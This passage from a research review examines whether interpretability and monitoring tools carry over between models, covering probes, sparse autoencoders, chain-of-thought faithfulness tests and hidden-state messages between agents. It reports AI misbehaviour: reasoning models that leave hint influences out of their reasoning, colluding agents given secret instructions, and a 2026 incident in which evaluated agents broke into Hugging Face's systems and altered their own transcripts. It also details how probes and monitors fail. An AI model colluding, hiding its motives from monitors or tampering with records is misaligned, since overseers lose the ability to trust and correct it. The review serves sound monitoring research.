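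Someone who studied the base model and recorded which features respond to harmful requests would have the wrong list for the chat model, even though the SAE passes the usual reconstruction test. Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat formatting and the base model's at a line break after the request, so both the text and the model differed. Still, the intervention is good evidence that the features on the chat model's list matter for refusal in that model.

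### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and often stop to correct themselves. Many smaller ones are made by distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes an existing model on a stronger model's written reasoning. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) compared three distilled Qwen models with their base versions using a crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once so that each feature has a direction in both.

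One such feature seemed to represent self-correction in the distilled model, and the crosscoder also found a direction for it in the base model. But steering the base model with that direction did not make it correct itself more often, and removing features suggested that they had no causal role there. The paper interprets the base model's direction as merely tracking the word "wait". If so, a self-correction label copied from the distilled model would fit the text where the direction is active but misdescribe what the base model computes. Galichin and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues that found a direction for backtracking already present in base models. The two findings may be compatible, since a base model could contain a direction that its later layers barely use until further training.

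Another approach is to train new SAEs for the new kind of text. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) did this for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, with one SAE for problems it solved with written reasoning and another for problems it answered directly. This avoids relying on an old SAE, but makes the features hard to compare. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs can share fewer than half their features when only the random seed differs. The two SAEs in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* also differed in the amount of text, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. Finding a feature in only one of them is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it in only one mode.

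### Compressed models

Pruning shrinks a model by deleting weights. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used WANDA, which scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input and removes the lowest-scoring weights. They removed half the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma, with attribute scores averaged over six attributes.

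| On the pruned model | Original SAE | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, residual stream | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Loss added, residual stream | 0.109 | 0.172 |
| Separation of attributes, residual stream | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained, feed-forward output | 0.631 | 0.750 |
| Separation of attributes, feed-forward output | 0.61 | 0.36 |

Separation of attributes tests whether researchers can use the features to change one fact, such as the country the model associates with a city, without changing another, such as the city's language. On the feed-forward output, the retrained SAE explained more variance but did much worse on this test for all six attributes. (The original SAE's score of 0.631 comes from a run with an inconsistent baseline loss, but a lightly pruned copy of that SAE, measured normally, scored 0.633.) On the residual stream, the original SAE also added less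 loss despite explaining slightly less variance. A team that chose its SAE by variance explained would have picked the worse one for changing a single fact.

This doesn't show that retraining is generally harmful. The original SAEs, from Gemma Scope, had seen billions of tokens, and the new ones may have needed more training. The training text also differed. Gupte and colleagues retrained on the Pile, a public collection they believed the original SAEs had used, but Lieberum and colleagues describe training the originals on text like that used for the first Gemma models.

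The study is also rare in showing whether a known failure returns after refitting. Feature absorption, in which a general feature develops gaps because more specific features cover those cases instead, did return, as would be expected if the sparsity penalty causes it. On the residual stream, the average share of a feature's contribution absorbed by others rose from 0.11 in the original SAE to 0.36 in the retrained one, while complete absorption almost disappeared, falling from 0.10 to 0.001. (A caption in the paper calls higher scores better, which conflicts with the paper's own definitions.) Because the form of absorption changed, an analyst who knew only the gaps in the original SAE would not have known where to look in the retrained one.

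Companies also compress models by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Gupte and colleagues did not test quantization, and rounding every weight slightly might affect activations quite differently from deleting half the weights.

### Models of other sizes and generations

Researchers have long hoped to study small models and apply the results to large ones. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits for simple tasks during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities, and the kinds of components behind them, appeared after similar amounts of training text at every model size. The attention heads that performed a given function sometimes changed later in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. In Trott's terms, the functional description carried over better than the positional one. This is encouraging for simple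 circuits, though all of these models are very small by current standards.

A fitted tool can't move directly between models of different sizes, because their activation vectors have different lengths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, get around this by fitting a map between the two models' residual streams. Suppose that such a map predicts the small model's activation from the large one's as h_small ≈ B·h_large + c. A probe for the small model then becomes a probe for the large one:

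w·h_small + b ≈ (Bᵀw)·h_large + (w·c + b)

The new weights are Bᵀw and the new constant is w·c + b. Fitting B and c requires running both models on the same text but doesn't require labels. Chen and colleagues report that probes and steering vectors moved between models recover most of the performance of ones fitted in the usual way. Starting from a small model's SAE also reduced the compute needed to train an SAE for the larger model by up to 50%. Some kinds of features transferred better than others.

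This is one of the more hopeful results on reuse because it suggests that models of different sizes represent many things in similar ways. But mistakes can transfer too. The formula gives the large model approximately the same score that the small model's probe would have given, so a probe that learned to detect an instruction will still do so in the large model. In the example with swapped entries, B swaps them back and turns w = (4, 1) into (1, 4), the same flawed probe that retraining produced.

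Some failures may only appear at larger sizes, like the reversal of the truth probe during conversations with Gemma 3.

An intervention can also have the same effect in two models for different reasons. Farrell and colleagues tried to make chat models from two generations of Gemma fail questions about hazardous biology. Whenever a chosen biology feature was active, they set its strength to a negative number, which pushes the activations away from that feature's direction. Both models then answered fewer questions correctly. This may be because the direction carries the relevant knowledge, or because the feature only detects the topic and any large push is enough to disrupt the answer.

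To tell these apart, Farrell and colleagues kept the detector but pushed along randomly chosen features instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this worked much less well, so the choice of feature mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random features worked as well as the original ones, which fits the explanation that the push merely disrupts the model. The experiments also used different layers, SAEs and ways of choosing features, so the change of model may not explain the different results. Either way, seeing the same effect in both models would not have been enough to conclude that it had the same cause.

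### Different architectures

Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers that generate text one token at a time. Recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV carry forward a compressed state of fixed size as they read. In 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose adapted several transformer methods for recurrent models, including steering and a technique for reading intermediate predictions, and found that most of them worked. This is evidence only that the methods can be refitted; nobody expected vectors fitted on a transformer to work unchanged in a recurrent model.

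Diffusion language models, a newer alternative, start with a sequence of masked positions and fill them in over several rounds, using context on both sides. Researchers fitting an SAE to one must therefore decide whether to collect activations at masked or unmasked positions. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried both on the diffusion models Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. The SAEs reconstructed activations well, and a language model could write explanations of their features that predicted when those features were active.

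In some early layers, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the model's loss. Wang and colleagues present this as a favourable result, and it may be useful in practice. But it is not evidence of a more faithful explanation, because an SAE that improves the model's predictions has changed the computation it is supposed to describe.

Steering with SAE features often worked better in the diffusion models than in comparable ordinary ones. In the deepest layer tested, Dream scored 0.38 and Qwen-2.5-7B scored −0.02 on a combined measure of how well steering added the concept and how fluent the text stayed. Qwen scored slightly higher at one middle layer, 0.14 to Dream's 0.11. The interventions were not equivalent, because Wang and colleagues steered all positions in Dream again in each of 30 rounds, so Dream's advantage may come from repeated steering rather than better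 features.

Wang and colleagues also applied SAEs trained on the base version of Dream to its instruction-tuned version. At the five shallower layers they tested, from layer 1 to layer 23, these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as SAEs trained on the tuned model and added only slightly more loss. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base SAE added much more loss, especially on the model's own responses to instructions. Wang and colleagues infer that the base SAE at this layer misses directions that matter for following instructions. They did not test whether features kept their meaning at the layers where transfer succeeded.

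This failure at the deepest layer may have nothing to do with diffusion. Kissane and colleagues used only middle layers, and neither Galichin and colleagues nor Lieberum and colleagues went much beyond three-quarters of the way through their chat models. The same failure could exist in ordinary chat models without showing up in those tests. Checking the last few layers of an ordinary chat model would help settle this.

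Other designs remove something that a method depends on. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Researchers can still fit probes and SAEs to its residual stream, but a circuit found on one prompt may run through experts that the next prompt never uses. If a model reasons in its activations without writing tokens, someone who monitors chains of thought has nothing to read, and refitting will not help. Researchers could still use probes, but would find them harder to validate because they could no longer check the written reasoning for what a model believed when it lied.

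## Reading reasoning text, messages and written explanations

A company that switches to a new model can keep reading its agents' reasoning as before, because reading doesn't require a tool fitted to a particular model. But the new model's text may reflect what the model computes less accurately. Readers would have trouble noticing this, since misleading reasoning can be as fluent as accurate reasoning.

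### What a text must contain and do

A text can reveal how a model came to act as it did only if it contains the relevant information and helped produce the action. Suppose the software agent from the earlier example works through the failed test in writing and drafts its report from those notes. The notes affect the report, but they never mention that the agent wants to avoid annoying the user. If the agent does write down this motive but would have reported a pass whatever it wrote, the statement may be accurate, but it didn't influence the report.

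A monitor can still use the accurate sentence as long as such sentences keep appearing alongside false reports. But this is only an association, and it may fail in a new setting, as it did for the probes that had learned an instruction. The link should be more robust if the model needs the text to work out what to do.

### Hints and edits

To test whether reasoning contains the relevant information, researchers need to know what influenced the answer, and one way to know is to plant the influence themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version of this test in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is chosen at random from the options the model didn't pick. They keep only the cases where the model switches to B and check whether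 its reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than comparable models that don't reason at length. That study used only hints about what someone else believes, on one set of questions.

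These rates depend on what researchers count. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 120 of 1,000 questions, but would have made 20 of those switches anyway because its answers vary from run to run. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of the 120 cases, the apparent rate is 42%. Only about 100 of the switches were due to the hint, so the rate among those could be as high as 50%.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's reasoning text doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option B more closely and find a good argument for it. If the model writes down that argument and relies on it, the text is incomplete but not false. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it, so searching the text for the hint can mislead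 whether or not the hint appears.

An incomplete account may be as bad for a monitor as a false one. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work that, for this reason, separates faithfulness from monitorability. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors, and the extent of this problem varies sharply between model families.

To test whether the reasoning text helps produce the answer, researchers have to change the text. *Lie to Me* describes three ways researchers edited the reasoning of Claude models. They cut it short, inserted a mistake, or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it didn't need that half. If it adopts an inserted mistake, it was relying on the text at that point. If it doesn't, it may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake. A paraphrase that changes the answer suggests that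 something other than the meaning of the words affected it.

Neither kind of test replaces the other. Editing the software agent's notes could show that its report depends on them, but wouldn't reveal the motive the agent left out. A hint test could show that the agent tends to omit such things, but not whether it uses what it does write.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to long agent runs. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short questions, which such models can often answer without writing out any reasoning. An agent tracking thirty steps probably relies more on its notes, so editing them should affect it more. But it also has more opportunities to leave something out. We therefore can't use how often models mentioned a professor's opinion to estimate how often an agent would write down an intention to deceive.

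### Messages that no one acts on

The same two requirements apply to messages between agents. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defines positive signalling as when an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening as when those messages change what another agent does. An agent's messages can meet the first definition without affecting what any other agent does.

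Suppose one agent decides in each round whether to deploy some code, and first sends a second agent the word "green" or "red". Over 100 rounds, this happens:

| | Sends "green" | Sends "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys | 40 | 10 |
| Waits | 10 | 40 |

Someone who reads "green" can predict a deployment with 80% confidence instead of 50%. One can measure this link by the mutual information between the action a and the message m,

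Σ p(a, m) log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))] = 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.28 bits

where 0 would mean no link and 1 bit would mean that the message always gives the action away. Now suppose that the second agent starts its own work in 70% of rounds after "green" and in 70% after "red". The messages have no effect on it. If someone replaced them with random words, both agents would carry on exactly as before, and the first agent's messages would still predict its actions.

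Lowe and colleagues found almost this pattern in agents they had trained to play simple games. In each round, two agents saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged messages, and chose their actions. In the smallest games, the strength of the link between an agent's messages and its own actions was 0.202 (measured with natural logarithms). The researchers then trained other agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery, so that no agent could learn anything from them. For these agents, the figure was 0.198, indistinguishable from the first. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing a message had almost no effect on the recipient's choice.

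The link between messages and actions arose because each agent computed both with the same layers. Those layers learned to separate situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output tended to vary with the action. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, the link fell to 0.028. The recipients had little to gain from using the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

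Lowe and colleagues suspect that an agent's messages could correlate with its state even when it isn't communicating, wherever actions and messages share layers. Language-model agents share these layers, so such a correlation is weak evidence that they are communicating. The agents in the study also ignored the messages they received, but this is less likely to carry over to language models, because developers train them to respond to text.

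A drop in performance when messages are removed does not reliably show that agents were using the messages' content. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on any unusual input, such as a blank message, even if the usual messages contain nothing useful. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adds that a channel can help agents during training just by giving them extra capacity. A better test is to replace a message with a normal one from another occasion.

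### Agents that exchange hidden states

Some newer systems let agents pass each other activations or other internal vectors instead of text. People can't read these messages, so researchers have to decode them. The 2026 study *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* analysed a system of four such agents working on mathematics, science questions and code. A linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from the hidden states, and each agent's role could be recovered with similar accuracy.

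The hidden states also contained information about whether the answer was correct, but the same signal was equally present in single agents working alone, so the study attributes it to the underlying model, not to collaboration. The agents' states were also highly redundant with one another. Successfully decoding the agents' roles is less impressive if the roles come from different prompts, as they usually do, because a classifier could just detect the prompt.

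Decoding shows only what a message contains. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the recipient uses it. They studied LatentMAS, a system in which one agent passes on its key-value cache, the vectors that its attention layers have stored for the tokens it has processed. In one experiment, only the sender saw a list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word. The recipient had to say which name went with a given word, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In another, both agents saw a medical exam question. These are the results for the model Qwen3-8B:

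| What the recipient gets | Correct answers, private list | Change in accuracy, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The right cache | 100% | – |
| A cache from an irrelevant list | 24% | not tested |
| A cache from another example | 11% | −0.4 points |
| A blank cache | 2% | −14.7 points |

With the private list, the recipient clearly reads the message. A cache from another example pushed accuracy below chance, because the recipient often gave the correct answer for the other list. On the medical questions, a cache from the wrong question works about as well as the right one, although the blank cache makes the channel look important. The recipient apparently needs some normal cache to function, but not the sender's reasoning about the specific question.

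Cheng and colleagues found the same contrast in other models. On ordinary mathematics and science benchmarks, using the right cache instead of a mismatched one changed the accuracy of three Qwen3 models by less than the 2.8-point gain over text reported for LatentMAS. They also gave two other systems the private-list test, which requires the transferred information. One system transferred only part of it, and the other showed no detectable transfer.

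A small overall effect can also hide larger ones. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that messages lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on school mathematics by 1.00 point. A message from another question lowered it by 6.17 points compared with no message, and the right content then raised it by 5.17:

−6.17 + 5.17 = −1.00

Both effects changed sign in the 8-billion-parameter model. These results come from only 100 questions for the smaller model and 60 for the larger one. Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions in each of five runs on the same benchmark and found no such benefit from the right content. The 5.17 points may therefore be an overestimate, although differences in how the two teams ran LatentMAS could also explain the different results.

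*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* is consistent with the view that it matters whether a task needs communication between agents. Removing the transfer between agents did not hurt performance on mathematics and science. On code, agents that shared hidden states did better than a single agent, but agents that exchanged text did substantially better still.

Hidden messages can still carry content that affects the answer. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) split the two facts needed for each question between two agents. Accuracy was 80.8% with the right hidden message and 46.8% with one from another example. Some of this 34-point gap may arise because the wrong message is misleading, since Cheng and colleagues found that a mismatched list did worse than an irrelevant one.

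The effect of a hidden channel seems to depend more on what information the recipient lacks than on what a classifier can decode. An auditor who tests agents on ordinary benchmarks could conclude that they ignore their hidden messages, but this could be wrong when each agent holds information that the others need.

### Explanations by another model

A separate language model can also write an explanation of what an agent is doing. It writes after the agent has acted, so its text plays no part in producing that action. The quality of the explanation is limited by the information the model receives and how well the model uses it.

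*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested such explanations on an agent that estimates electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The agent keeps an explicit numerical estimate of demand, which the researchers could read directly, and is not itself a language model. At each step, a language model received the agent's old and new estimates, the latest reading, a forecast and the chosen action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action.

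Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to the demand reading for ten steps in a row. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. They collected 30 explanations in total from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model. None of the models called the reading suspicious, pointed out a discrepancy with the earlier trend or recommended a check. At the last step, GPT-4o described the agent's action as a routine response to rising demand.

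Raval and colleagues do not conclude that language models can't notice corrupted inputs. They tried only one size of corruption and didn't check whether a simple statistical detector would have caught it. They also defined a looser standard, under which any doubt about the reading would count, but have not reported results for it. The prompt told the models to focus on practical implications, "not the math", which discourages the check they needed to make.

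The published example suggests that the missing detector is the most serious gap. The false reading was 52,780 megawatts, 480 above the forecast of 52,300, and the agent's average forecast error in normal operation was 403. Even an ideal reader might not have raised an alarm from that step alone. The models received one step at a time, so they couldn't detect that the readings had been high for ten steps. The failure may therefore come from this limited input, in which case a better model would not fix it. The sample is also small. Finding no warnings in 30 explanations would be compatible with a true warning rate of nearly 10% even if the explanations were independent, and they are not, because they cover ten consecutive steps.

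In a second test, the agent had changed generation in the wrong direction, even though its own planner rated an action in the opposite direction as better. The models were given 20 cases each and justified the action in 80 to 95% of them. But the prompt asked them to explain why the agent had chosen the action, which presupposes a good reason. Raval and colleagues have not yet tried a neutral question. Their results are a reason to test any explainer on known errors before relying on it, but the rates may differ with another prompt.

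### Evidence from a real incident

Investigators of a real incident have to work with the records that exist, because they can't choose what to plant in a prompt. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what the agents had done and why.

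METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR also interviewed nine researchers. To connect the messages with the transcripts, METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. From a random sample of 100 messages, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

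Such records can show that an agent read a message, wrote that it would act on it, and then did, but not whether it would have acted differently without the message or the written reasoning. To test that, the investigators would have had to edit the text and run the model again, but they had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted it after the incident.

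Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and agents had altered some entries. METR found only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out others. Even intact reasoning was often hard to interpret without a lot of context, and METR was unsure what some passages meant.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Some of the agents were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading. The conclusions about motives therefore depend on both the agents' reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol's account of it, and either could be wrong.

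The AI analysts categorized the reasons 100 of the agents gave for joining the attack. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and considers the two most common primary motives hard to tell apart. It also could not determine how much coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them. One researcher suggested that the agents cooperated partly because they had been trained to collaborate in some situations. METR did not investigate this, and reading the transcripts might not have settled it, since a model can have a habit from training without writing about it.

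## What a comparison between settings would have to show

Mohsin and Rahman found that probes for collusion respond to the instruction to collude, and Kumar found that probes for deception in single models respond to the instruction to lie. These look like the same failure, but finding out whether they have the same cause would take a single study covering both settings. Comparing the numbers from the two existing studies can't show this, because Kumar tested Gemma 3 models on factual questions, while Mohsin and Rahman mostly tested Qwen3-14B in committees of agents that hold a discussion and then vote, and the studies also used different layers, labels and measures.

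### One question and one measure

Suppose five AI agents read a case file, discuss which of two suppliers a hospital should choose, and then vote. Two of them have a secret instruction to push for the worse supplier. In the single-agent version, one agent, which may have the same instruction, reads the same file and advises a manager. The researchers suspect that in both settings their probe detects the instruction rather than the agent's decision to follow it.

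Researchers first need to specify the quantity they will measure, which Joshi and colleagues call the estimand. Here it could be the drop in recall at a 1% false alarm rate when they delete the instruction from the text the probe reads. They should reset the threshold after the deletion, using negatives edited in the same way. Otherwise a uniform shift in the scores would count as lost recall.

The comparison also has to use the same unit in both settings. A group monitor often uses the highest score of any agent, so a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate per agent could give nearly 5% per group of five. A single-agent monitor with the same threshold would look better only because it scores fewer agents. Scoring individual agents in both settings avoids this problem.

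Labels should depend on what an agent did, not on the prompt it received. For example, an agent could count as positive if it recommends the worse supplier but names the better one when asked separately, without the instruction. The same rule must apply in both settings, because the choice of rule can change the results substantially. Mohsin and Rahman trained one probe on agents that all had the same prompt and could choose whether to collude. When they counted agents as colluders only if they both agreed in private and voted accordingly, the probe separated instructed colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.93, which fell to 0.73 when the instruction was deleted. When they used the vote alone, the figures were 0.81 and 0.62. The AUROCs differ by more than 0.1 between the two rules, but the drop is about 0.2 under either, which is a good reason to compare drops between settings rather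 than absolute levels.

### One change at a time

The committee and the single adviser differ in several ways at once, so the researchers need intermediate versions. They could start with two colluders who can message each other privately, then remove the private channel, then remove the second colluder. Next, they could replace the four honest agents with a recording of their messages from an earlier run, so that the remaining agent reads the same kind of discussion but nobody responds to what it writes. Finally, they could replace the recording with background documents of the same length. If the failure disappears when they introduce the recording, it probably depends on live interaction. If it disappears only at the last step, having a discussion in the prompt matters more.

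For a failure first found in single agents, researchers would test the same versions in reverse order. Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark includes one intermediate version, in which a lone agent in a group gets the instruction and has no private channel. This version changes several things at once, but the agents' behaviour stays comparable. The lone agents voted for the intended option, meaning the one that the instruction told them to push, in 43% of episodes, and all the colluders did so in 41% of theirs.

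### Manipulating the suspected cause

To show that the instruction causes the failure, the researchers have to change the instruction and see whether the failure changes with it. Finding the failure in every version is not enough. If they rerun the agents without the instruction, the agents will mostly stop pushing for the worse supplier, and there will be nothing left to detect. Mohsin and Rahman instead kept the messages their agents had already written and had the model reread them with the instruction deleted, which removed the cue without changing the behaviour.

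Unfamiliar text can lower a probe's score by itself, so the researchers also need a control, such as deleting an unrelated passage of equal length. If that lowers recall by 0.05 in both settings, they can attribute only the remaining drop in each setting to removing the instruction. They could also add the instruction where it should make no difference, for example by quoting it in a compliance manual that honest agents read. A probe that relies on the instruction should then raise more false alarms.

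Placebos are just as useful for interventions on activations. When Mohsin and Rahman erased their probe's direction from the colluders' activations, collusion succeeded 26% of the time instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction left the rate at 43%, so the drop depended on which direction was erased.

### Comparing two drops

Suppose deleting the instruction cuts recall from 0.90 to 0.50 in the committee. A drop from 0.85 to 0.47 in the single adviser would support a shared cause, because the two drops are similar (0.40 and 0.38). A drop from 0.85 to only 0.82 would mean that the probe can hardly depend on the instruction in that setting, though it may still fail there for another reason.

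The number to estimate is the difference between the drops,

D = (0.90 − 0.50) − (0.85 − 0.47) = 0.02

or 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37 in the second case. Each recall r, measured on n independent positives, has a variance of about r(1 − r)/n. If all four recalls come from separate episodes, the standard error of D is the square root of the sum of the four variances, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

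| Positives per condition | D when the second drop is 0.38 | D when the second drop is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.41 to 0.45 | −0.03 to 0.77 |
| 200 | −0.10 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| 900 | −0.04 to 0.08 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

With 15 positives per condition, both intervals include zero. A paper could report "no significant difference" between drops of 0.40 and 0.03 because the study was too small to detect one. It would be equally wrong to treat a statistically significant drop in one setting and a nonsignificant drop in the other as evidence that the settings differ, since drops of nearly the same size can produce that result.

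To show that two drops are about equal, researchers have to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would ignore, before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could always pick a margin wide enough to claim equivalence. Suppose they choose 0.10 because a smaller difference would not change how they train or use the probe. They can then claim equivalence only if the whole interval for D lies between −0.10 and 0.10. In the left-hand column, 900 positives per condition are enough for this, but 200 are not. If the true difference is 0.02, a study with 900 has about an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Researchers should also set a minimum size for each drop, because two drops of zero would count as equal too.

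Scoring the same episodes with and without the instruction reduces the number of episodes needed. If deleting the instruction only ever turns catches into misses, about 600 episodes per setting would be enough, each scored twice. But episodes based on the same case file resemble one another, which raises the number needed. With 20 episodes per case and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many.

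The comparison works poorly if the probe's starting recall differs greatly between settings. A recall of 0.30 can't fall by 0.40, however much the probe relies on the instruction.

### Several models and tasks

Mohsin and Rahman repeated their deletion test on a second task, code review, and with two more models. They had written down in advance that the result would count as replicated if the AUROC was at least 0.90 with the instruction and at most 0.75 without it.

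| Test | With the instruction | Without it | 95% interval without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, Qwen3-14B (original result) | 1.00 | 0.61 | not reported |
| Code review, Qwen3-14B | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Committee, Qwen3-32B | 0.999 | 0.774 | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| Committee, Mistral-Small-24B | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

By this rule, code review replicates the finding and the other two tests do so only partly. But all three intervals include 0.75, so the different verdicts mean little. The drops are more informative. They range from 0.20 to 0.39, so the instruction matters in every case, though not equally. With an equivalence margin of 0.10, the other drops would not count as equal to the original one. They could still share a cause with it, because the probes may also have used other information to different degrees. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the instruction accounts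 for most of the signal. This fits the original result better than the results for the two other models, where more than half of the AUROC's margin over chance remained after the deletion.

Testing a few models supports only a modest claim about models in general. Even if a failure appears in all three models tested, the share of models that have it could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. This bound assumes that the three are a random sample, but researchers usually pick whichever open models are convenient.

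### How many negatives a false-alarm rate needs

Recall at 1% false alarms is meaningful only if the study has enough negatives to measure 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Mohsin and Rahman point out that an earlier collusion benchmark had at most 36 negatives in each group of its transfer tests, so "1% false alarms" there meant none. With no false alarms in 36 negatives, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is still about 8%. Bounding the rate at 1% takes about 300 negatives with no false alarms, or about 470 with one. Bounding it at 0.1% takes about 3,000 with none.

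Their main test set had 1,900 negatives, so a 1% false-alarm rate meant 19 false alarms. For the 0.1% rate they extended the set to 3,894 negatives, which still meant only about four false alarms. With so few, the true rate could be more than twice the stated one.

### When the ranking transfers but the threshold doesn't

Mohsin and Rahman also tested each probe on the other task without refitting anything. The probe trained on committee votes had an AUROC of 0.994 on code review, and the one trained on code review had an AUROC of 0.966 on committee votes. But the thresholds that gave false alarms on 1% of honest episodes in the original task gave them on 2.5% and 4.0% in the new one.

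This result would look like a success if a study reported only AUROC, and like a failure if it reported only false alarms. Researchers should report both, because the two kinds of failure have different remedies. Here the company can reset the threshold using honest episodes from the new task, but it needs many of them. If it uses the highest score among 99 honest episodes as the threshold, the false-alarm rate will be 1% on average, but about one such threshold in twenty will have a true rate above 3%. With 999 honest episodes and a threshold that nine of them exceed, about one threshold in twenty will have a true rate above roughly 1.6%.

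The high AUROC may only mean that a shortcut transferred, because colluders receive an instruction in both tasks. The tasks also have the same episode structure, and one person wrote all the scenarios. A shortcut could also have transferred with Nyoma's shared template.

### Which controls apply outside collusion

Mohsin and Rahman list nine controls for tests of collusion monitors. All of them have a counterpart for single agents.

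| Control for collusion monitors | Counterpart for a single agent |
|---|---|
| Score every attempt before the vote | Score the agent before it makes the false statement |
| Include agents that have the instruction but refuse it | Include agents told to lie that tell the truth |
| Delete the instruction from the context | The same |
| Compare different decisions under one prompt | The same, if the agent's choices vary |
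| Try a classifier that sees only metadata | The same, using length, position and number of steps |
| Build the best possible reader of the public discussion | Build the best possible reader of the text that a rival monitor sees |
| Test a goal that no prompt mentions | Train the behaviour into the weights |
| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with intervals | The same |
| Set thresholds on new wordings and new tasks | The same |

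The metadata control takes little work and can change how impressive a result looks. A classifier using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size distinguished colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.883, but it distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.542.

The control for the public discussion changes most between settings. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the intended option in public before the vote, so even a perfect reader of the discussion would have had almost no evidence. A company that reads everything its single agent writes, including its reasoning, may have much more. A probe's advantage over text monitors could then shrink even if the probe works as well as before.

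Most of this list concerns classifiers, so patching, steering and SAEs need other controls. For patching and steering, the controls can be random directions or activations from unrelated prompts. For SAEs, Heap and colleagues used networks with random weights.

### What current benchmarks vary

Existing benchmarks make some of these comparisons, but not the one between single agents and groups. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding circuits and concepts inside language models, covers four tasks and four models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters, plus a model trained to contain a known circuit. It holds constant the measures and the altered prompts that supply activations for patching, and scores entrants on a private test set.

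One track asks whether a circuit can stand in for the whole network. The benchmark keeps a share k of the network's connections, replaces the rest with activations from the altered prompt, and computes

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing kept))

where m is the difference in score between two possible answers. If f is 1, the circuit reproduces that difference exactly. The error is the average distance of f from 1 over many values of k, so 0 is best.

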